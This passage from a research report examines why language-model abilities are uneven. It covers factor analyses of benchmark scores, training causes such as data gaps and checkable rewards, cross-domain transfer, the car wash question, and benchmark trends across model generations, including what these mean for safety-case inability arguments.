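Researchers disagree about how many factors there are, as well as what causes them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor was enough to account for the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks, and that it explained 75% of the total variance. Zhu also cites two studies that found more factors, by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) and Maimon and colleagues (2026).

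| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Test of a theory from human psychology | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
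| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |

Any table with 12 columns has up to 12 components, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which of them are more than noise. Kaiser's rule is to keep every component whose variance is greater than 1, the variance of a single rescaled test. Components can easily exceed that threshold by chance when a study has many tests and few models. With 60 models and 44 tests, random scores would produce more than a dozen components with variance above 1.

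Parallel analysis is stricter. The analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its variance is larger than that of its counterpart in nearly all of them. In Zhu's data, the first component had a variance of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79 from the random tables, and the second had 0.91 against 1.57, so only the first passed. A third method, which keeps a factor if it improves the statistical fit enough to justify the added complexity, selected four factors on the same data.

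Parallel analysis can detect smaller factors when the sample includes more models, because chance patterns are weaker. With Kearns's 4,395 models, the threshold set by random data would be only about 1.1 for the largest component. His five factors and Zhu's one are therefore compatible, since Zhu's sample may be too small to reveal the weaker ones. The studies also cover different tests and different ranges of model age and size, and a wide range makes a single dominant factor more likely.

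Another test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu hid the results of four benchmarks, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the other 11. These four imitate paid or multi-step work, such as operating a computer by typed commands or handling a bank's customer requests. With a simple linear method, a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, while three factors explained 81%.

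That improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better. When Zhu used decision-tree methods instead, the single average predicted better. But the tree methods made larger errors throughout, and having three inputs may let them fit noise too easily in a sample of 96, so the linear result deserves more weight. It suggests that the tests contain some information that one number doesn't capture, even though the extra factors are too weak to pass parallel analysis.

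### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

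The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. But early language models trained only to predict the next word of web text soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if one ability improved everything. Still, the material might also help with other tasks. The truth could easily be a mix of the two, with a broad shared ability and additional skills that developers must pay for.

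Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether scores reflect one general ability or several. The eight models in the coding and vision example came from a purely contingent world, where the two abilities were unrelated within each generation, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.9. A deep world could produce the same figure. Adjusting for release date doesn't solve the problem, because some developers have far more money than others at any given time and can spend more on improving every skill. This makes the scores correlate even among models released in the same month.

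### What would tell them apart

One test Epoch AI proposes is to find a benchmark that measures an unusual skill and whose questions did not leak into the training data, then check whether scores on it follow the general factor. They should if the factor reflects one underlying ability, but not if it depends on which skills developers choose to train, because no developer has paid for this one. However, outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make the available examples unrepresentative.

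Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with that average.

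Neither figure is precise. With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, and the researchers switched off reasoning for two of the models on the pattern tests. The low figure may still reflect a real difference, because the pattern-test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. Only six models took both, however.

It is also unclear which ability the image tests isolate. On the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same situation. It could evidently do the reasoning once it had the information in words, so its lower score probably reflects trouble reading the images.

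A training experiment would be more decisive. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on coding and the other on the same amount of ordinary text, then test both on skills that neither had practised. The deep explanation would gain support if the coding copy improved at everything, and the contingent one if it improved only at coding and closely related tasks. Comparing released models cannot replace this experiment, because developers change size, data and training methods at once. Studies of how far reinforcement learning transfers between domains come closer to this design.

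Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several would affect what a developer can do about risk. If abilities rise together only because developers train them together, a developer could decline to train a dangerous skill and so preserve the safety margin in an argument that the model is incapable of harm, provided that the skill did not overlap with one that customers want. This would be hard for network attacks, which draw on the same knowledge of software as ordinary programming. If abilities rise together because they depend on one general ability, any improvement in the product would reduce the margin. In either case, an evaluator should expect abilities to rise together for as long as developers keep paying for broad improvement, and that investment could itself be a common cause of safety-case failures.

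All these studies measure success at tasks, which limits their use in a safety case. Kearns notes that his puzzles don't assess whether a model follows its users' intentions. Most standard benchmarks don't either. A general factor in such scores may help predict a model's capabilities, but it provides no evidence about what the model would try to do.

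## Why training produces uneven abilities

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, often with images as well. Developers then train it further on chosen tasks. Much of this second stage is now reasoning training, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers after a long chain of written steps. A model may be weak at a task because the pretraining collection contains few examples of it, or because developers have no reliable way to reward it. A model can also fail because it misreads a picture, or because it follows a conspicuous detail in a question and misses the point. These causes overlap, but they have different implications for how long a weakness will last.

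### Gaps in the training data

A model that learns by imitation does best on inputs like those it has seen. Bhatia (2026) showed this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions and nothing else. Each solution contained a random starting board followed by the list of tiles to move.

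The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards but failed on a board one move from the solution. When the board was already solved, the model made several moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training set probably contained no easy starting boards. Every solution passed through nearly solved positions just before it ended, but those boards were never written out in the text. The model had learned to continue from scrambled starts, but this skill did not extend to easy ones. Frontier models learn from far more varied data, so their gaps are harder to predict.

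What a network learns also depends on what its training target requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, on boards with numbers in five slots. The correct prediction depended only on the total in the first slot and on a switch that earlier boards turned on or off. After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10%.

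The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predictions were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. Supplying the exact totals reduced the errors, but some remained, so missing information was only part of the problem. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

### Weak perception

Models may have a similar problem with images. Developers commonly train them on pictures paired with captions, and a caption such as "a busy street market" doesn't require the model to know how many people are there or exactly where they stand. A typical model also converts the picture into a fixed set of numbers before it reasons. If the conversion loses a thin line or merges two small objects, reasoning can't recover them.

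Some failures largely disappear when a model is given the same information as text, as GPT-5's did on Haznitrama and colleagues' box search. However, a text description can make a task easier by picking out the details that matter, so this comparison may overstate how much perception contributes to the failures.

A program can draw millions of pictures with a known number of objects and grade every answer, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain the low counting scores on HumanSightBench. Developers may have put less effort into counting than into programming, or the way models encode pictures may limit what extra training can achieve. Test scores alone don't distinguish these explanations.

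### Rewards for answers that can be checked

Reasoning training usually starts with a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes several attempts, the program scores each correct attempt 1 and the others 0, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct attempts. This works for arithmetic and for code that must pass a set of tests, but no comparable program can check whether a business strategy is wise.

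In a November 2025 essay, Karpathy explained jaggedness mainly by how far a model can practise a task. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the model must be able to restart the task, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. In a passage reposted by the website MarketNews, Karpathy wrote that mathematics and code meet these conditions and improve quickly, while creative work, strategic work, and tasks that need context and common sense lag behind.

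In a later post, described in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode answered simple questions badly while its best paid coding model could restructure a whole code base in an hour. This is weak evidence for the argument because voice mode runs on an older model than the coding product.

In a controlled test, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. For one copy, the prompts were competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. For another, they were open-ended chat prompts, and a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scored its whole responses.

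| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The checker was barely needed for ordinary mathematics and code, and helped slightly on the hardest problems. This counts against a strict version of Karpathy's argument. But open-ended ability did lag when training used only checkable rewards. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

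Developers can train a reward model on preferences to score work that no program can check, but its scores are only as good as those preferences. The model may score a persuasive strategy higher than a sound one. AlpacaEval 2 has the same limitation because another language model judges the responses.

### How far reasoning training transfers

Uneven rewards would matter little if practice in mathematics improved everything else, as the deep explanation of the general factor suggests it might. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 automatically graded problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain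 at a time, then tested each model on all six.

Scores in mathematics, code and science generally rose even when the model was trained on something else, though they rose less on the hardest tests. Scores in the other three domains improved little unless the model was trained on those domains. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, three 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39%.

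*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per domain. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
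| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training seems to help mathematics almost as much as mathematics training does. But the model tested started at about 40% on MATH500, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same base model, so much of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. This is less likely to explain the gain in logic, where accuracy rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic problems and never passed 33% after any other training.

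Both groups suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice could bring out the models' mathematical ability, but logic puzzles were rare, so the models had to learn to solve them. If this is right, data coverage partly determines what reasoning training can achieve, and the two are not really separate causes.

Training can also widen the gap between abilities. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mix of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on a competition test rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, then 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%.

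The training method can also affect which abilities improve and which decline. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, taught Qwen3-14B-Base mathematics in two ways. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other received rewards for correct answers. On the 2024 AIME contest, the imitating copy rose from 13.0% to 52.0% and the rewarded copy to 55.7%. But on a test of following instructions, the imitating copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the rewarded copy scored 70.0%. On a programming test, the imitating copy fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the rewarded copy rose to 40.6%.

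These experiments used mainly Qwen models, none above 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers train on many domains together, and Cheng and colleagues found that such mixtures did as well as single-domain training or better. Still, the results make it unlikely that practice in one domain would bring all the others up to the same level.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, describe this competition between abilities mathematically. Training consists of many small updates, and the share of update $t$ that goes to ability $i$ is

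$$E_i(t)=\frac{|\langle\nabla C_i,\,g_t\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle\nabla C_j,\,g_t\rangle|}$$

$C_i$ measures the ability, $g_t$ is the gradient that sets the update's direction, and the product in the numerator measures how strongly the update affects the ability. If an update raises coding by 8 units, and mathematics and counting by 1 unit each, the three shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Shu and Wei derive that gains will be uneven if the same abilities keep getting the largest shares of the improvement, which is close to true by definition. Their theory is more informative about coupling: practising one ability helps another if both depend on similar changes to the model, and harms it if they need opposite changes. The theory also predicts that making a model larger under the same narrow objective will leave some unevenness in place, and that extra training aimed at neglected abilities will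 revive them. Neither Shu and Wei nor Tsiokos tested a frontier model.

### Surface cues and the car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. It also cites a test by Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

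Training text presumably contains a lot of advice to walk short distances, and people rarely bother to write that you need to bring your car to a car wash. A model could easily learn to associate short distances with walking and miss the unstated requirement. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues studied the models' answers and not their training data, but they did measure the distance cue's effect.

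They used seven open models whose output probabilities they could read directly, and calculated

$$s(d)=\log\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

for distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive score favours walking. If a model fully applied the requirement, its score would be negative at every distance. For comparison, the researchers also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In every model the two curves had similar shapes:

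$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the models did take account of the need for the car, but this need only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount. In six models, a short distance outweighed it, and they switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only +0.9, so a shift of about −2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of roughly five to one for driving. It got the car wash right mainly because its initial preference for walking was weak.

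Li and colleagues also changed one phrase at a time. Contradicting the distance affected the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as contradicting the goal. With neutral replacement wording, the ratio was 1.2 to 19, so they treat this result as qualitative.

A model can also give the right answer by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%, and for human raters 96% and 10%. Questions like the car wash one were still the hardest. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

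Slightly newer models have the same weakness. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible task among numbers, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. The researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem would come up in everyday use.

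The models often have the knowledge they fail to apply. Wu and colleagues could often elicit it by removing the original task from the question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a template that makes the model write down the task before answering. If it writes that the task is to get the car to the car wash, the right answer follows easily. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with this template. When the same template was part of a longer prompt from a real product, the model got between 0 and 6 of 20 trials right.

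Wu and colleagues conclude that better prompts largely solve the problem, but Li and colleagues found little benefit. In their paired scenarios, only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model showed a clear improvement in telling when the requirement applied. Every question in Wu and colleagues' test contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every question as a trap would raise its score. Such a prompt wouldn't raise the score on the paired test, which is therefore the better guide to whether a prompt improves reasoning.

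In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach says Karpathy uses the car wash question to illustrate the verifiability argument. It's an odd example, because a program could easily check the answer. Notes published by MarketNews on a later Karpathy interview add a second factor, "training attention", which presumably means how much developers work on a task. That fits the car wash question better, because developers could train on such questions but have had more reason to train on code.

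### What each cause predicts

If a surface cue causes a failure, the failure should appear or disappear as the wording changes. One failed test is therefore weak evidence for an inability argument, since an attacker could rephrase the request. Developers may also fix failures on well-known examples first, so evaluators need new examples. Li and colleagues warn that the car wash question may already have entered training data.

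Perception failures should depend on the form of the input. A person who describes a picture in words may remove much of the difficulty, so weak perception would limit a model working alone more than one working with a skilled user.

Gaps from missing data should close once developers supply the data, and a small amount can be enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on 5,000 problems took a small model from failing most logic problems to solving nearly all of them. A safety margin that depends on missing data could disappear just as quickly.

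When a model is weak at a task because its work can't be checked, the gap should last until someone finds a way to grade that work. Other gaps will last even though success is easy to recognise, because a model can't practise a task often if each attempt takes months. Reward models trained on human judgments can narrow these gaps, but only as far as those judgments are sound.

A better grading method could also improve many lagging abilities at once. The Decoder mentions rumours of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI that would extend reinforcement learning to every domain, but notes that nothing concrete had shipped. If such a grader worked, it could cause safety arguments that relied on different weaknesses to fail together.

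## Whether unevenness has narrowed across model generations

Newer models have lost many of the weaknesses of earlier ones, but they may not have become less uneven. A new model can read clocks better than its predecessor and improve just as much in mathematics, already a strength, which leaves the spread between its abilities as wide as before. Models from different developers may also become less alike, so that one keeps a weakness another has lost. There is good evidence that individual weaknesses often disappear within a year or two. The evidence on whether the spread has narrowed is much weaker, and the evidence on whether models have come to differ more from each other is weaker still.

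### How fast old weak spots fill in

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning, made its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles easy for people and hard for models. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists Anthropic's model at 90%. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models. An inability argument that relied on this weakness would have needed replacing within half a year.

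Models have also become better at reading clocks but are still far behind people. ClockBench uses 180 analogue clocks to test whether models can tell the time, do calculations with it, work out where the hands would be after a rotation, and convert between time zones. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, The Decoder reported that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, against 89.1% for people. By spring 2026, the best model scored 50.1% and people 90.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting and gives its score as 50.6%.

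The gap between the best model and people shrank from 76 points to 40 in about seven months. Some of the narrowing may come from changes to the test or its scoring, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has 18.9% on a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. On that leaderboard, more reasoning did not help at first. Alibaba's ordinary Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and its "Thinking" version 14.4%, while GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 11.1%. The versions may differ in other ways, and GPT-5.4's later result suggests that the disadvantage did not last.

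A higher score can also mean that a model has learned one kind of picture rather than the general skill. IEEE Spectrum (2025) describes a study in which extra training on clock images raised models' scores, but the scores fell again on new clocks.

Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark is closer to practical work. The model gets a photo of half-built IKEA furniture, the manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter, and must identify the step where the builder made a mistake, if there was one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports that the best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The benchmark has only 60 photos, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, but the 52-point gain is much larger than that. The photos come from three pieces of furniture, and Epoch AI cautions that it is hard to tell how far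 the results apply to other physical tasks.

Models have been slower to overcome other visual weaknesses. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed to solve, but that their geometric reasoning was only on a par with young children's.

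In October 2026, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about photos and video clips that people answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and the median of 25 models 30.9%. Of more than 8,500 wrong answers, the developers attributed 94% to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning did not help and sometimes made the answers worse.

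A weakness can also come back. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in November 2026, Zvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He had thought "those days were behind us". This is one commentator's judgment, supported by user feedback he describes as mostly negative, but it is a reason to retest old weaknesses in each new model and to distrust any argument that assumes they only shrink.

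### Whether the spread between abilities has shrunk

The spread depends on a model's strong abilities as well as its weak ones, and many tests can no longer measure improvement in the strong ones. In 2025, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was 93%, about 80 points above the best ClockBench score when that test launched. By summer 2026, the best GPQA score was 94.6%, about 45 points above the ClockBench score from that spring. The profile looks much smoother, but the science score had only 7 points left to gain. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions.

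Comparisons with people avoid some of this problem. In the 2026 AI Index, they show large gaps in both directions. R&D World reports that the best model on the graduate science questions scored about 12 points above the human experts who validated them. On PaperArena, a test of scientific research tasks, the best system scored 38.8%, against 83.5% for experts with doctorates. That deficit is slightly larger than the one on clocks, so the weak spots included expert work as well as tasks a child could do.

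A model's average score can rise a great deal while its scores on the easiest and hardest tasks stay the same. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis asked nine models to write code that controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, averaged 29.1 out of 100 and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged 57.5. OpenAI's Astra improved from 46.1 in version 6 to 71.0 in version 6.2. Yet all nine models, old and new, navigated a warehouse perfectly, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

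The controls, as well as the models, may have contributed to the laundry failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve changed the control software but kept the same Astra model. Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which has no maximum score. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several domains. Those for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates.

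If two time horizons double equally often, the ratio between them stays the same. At one doubling every four months, an ability whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter would need 21 to 27 months to reach the other's present level. But the gap in hours would grow. If a model had horizons of two hours for software and two minutes for computer use, one doubling would raise them to four hours for software and four minutes for computer use. Whether unevenness has narrowed can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in hours. METR's comparison also predates the current models, and those models' OSWorld 2.0 scores don't convert into a time horizon.

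### Four abilities compared with people

A statistical model from September 2026 provides the most direct comparison of several AI abilities with human levels. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one number per AI model to four abilities. It also includes people as test-takers, in nine tiers from the average person to committees of domain experts.

One number can't describe the abilities of both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

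The four-axis index predicts the score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=g_b+(1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On an exam with four options per question, $g_b$ is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities match the difficulty should score 0.625.

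The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks most closely tied to it, then extended recent trends to estimate when the best models would pass each human tier.

| Axis | Typical tests | When the best models pass people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Already above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Skilled generalist about August 2026; committee of experts by mid-2027 |
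| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Average person probably passed; domain expert by spring 2027; top performer by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No forecast, for lack of results from current models |

Models have been above the human baselines on the science axis since 2023, so on these estimates they would pass the best people on that axis about five years before they did so on puzzles. The date for science is this early partly because the tests reward breadth of recall. Even chemists with doctorates scored only 43% on the chemistry questions, against 81% for the best model. Passing people on every axis would not make a model's capabilities even, since it could still be slightly better than people at one thing and vastly better at another.

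The index rests on a table of scores that is only 6% filled, with about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required that experts be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and favored estimates in which each new model improves on its predecessor. Because of the second assumption, the index provides little independent evidence that every ability is rising.

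Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier in agentic work. The forecasts also predate GPT-6 Astra, whose 95% score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests the fluid-intelligence dates may be too late.

The formula also adds the weighted abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This suits a science exam better than a long project that fails if any one step fails. A version that required every ability did not produce a stable answer. Still, the four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a version with one ability, which is good evidence that differences between people and models have more than one dimension.

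### Whether models differ more from each other

The leading developers' overall scores have converged. As of March 2026, four companies' best models were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The leaderboard uses a chess-style rating scale, on which a model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of the votes against the lower-rated model.

Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026. Fable was stronger in knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra was stronger in command-line software work and workflow automation. But in Journal du Net's comparison, Astra led by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research and development, so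 scientific work evidently requires more than one ability.

Weak spots can also disappear from one developer's models and persist in another's. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that in August 2025 all the leading models could be made to miscount the fingers on a pictured hand. A year later GPT and Gemini counted them correctly, but Fable still failed.

Models can also fail the same test for different reasons. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* (2026) reports that on the furniture photos, Gemini and Qwen models almost always assumed there was a mistake, whereas earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI often found none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game, while GPT-5.5 failed to condense its observations into a theory. In one game, Opus discovered the real mechanism on the second level but then turned to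 imaginary rules about punching holes.

These examples show that models differ now, but not that they differ more than they used to. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a change over time by sorting 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 into four periods. For each period, he ran a principal component analysis on the models' scores on four tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. The first component should capture nearly all the variance if models differ only in their overall level, and its share should fall if developers specialise.

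| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 (reasoning models) | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all enlarged the same kind of model until early 2024, then diverged as they added reasoning, tools and specialised training in code. This is plausible, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it. As he acknowledges, four models on four tests are too few for a significance test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which destroyed any real relationship between the tests, the first component still captured at least 64% of the variance in 5% of the shuffles. With only four models, it would tend to capture even more by chance.

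The comparison between the two middle periods is more reliable. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth test and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Release dates could explain some of this fall, because the earlier period lasts 13 months and the later one six, and a wider range of release dates tends to raise the correlations. Krakauer argues that they can't explain it because each period lasts only months.

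Scores near the top of a test could produce the same fall. Suppose a single ability determines the scores on four tests, apart from random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between any two tests is

$$r=\frac{10^2}{10^2+2^2}=0.96$$

and the first component's share is $(1+3r)/4$, or 97%. Now suppose the models crowd together near the maximum, so that their true scores vary by only 2 points. The correlation falls to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%, although the models still differ in just one ability. Krakauer himself warns that a test becomes useless for this kind of analysis once leading models approach its maximum.

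He also reports that most correlations turn negative after he removes the first component, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. Removing the component probably produces much of this negative correlation arithmetically. Because the five tests have nearly equal weight, the first component is almost a plain average, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between abilities.

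When Krakauer pooled all the models, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, though he notes that the large differences between early models would hide a recent decline. In Zhu's data from July 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning models, the share was 79% across 12 other tests. Krakauer's measure was at about that level in mid-2024, so Zhu's result shows no sign of a collapse. Models may well have specialised somewhat, but these studies cannot establish that.

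### The bias in new benchmarks

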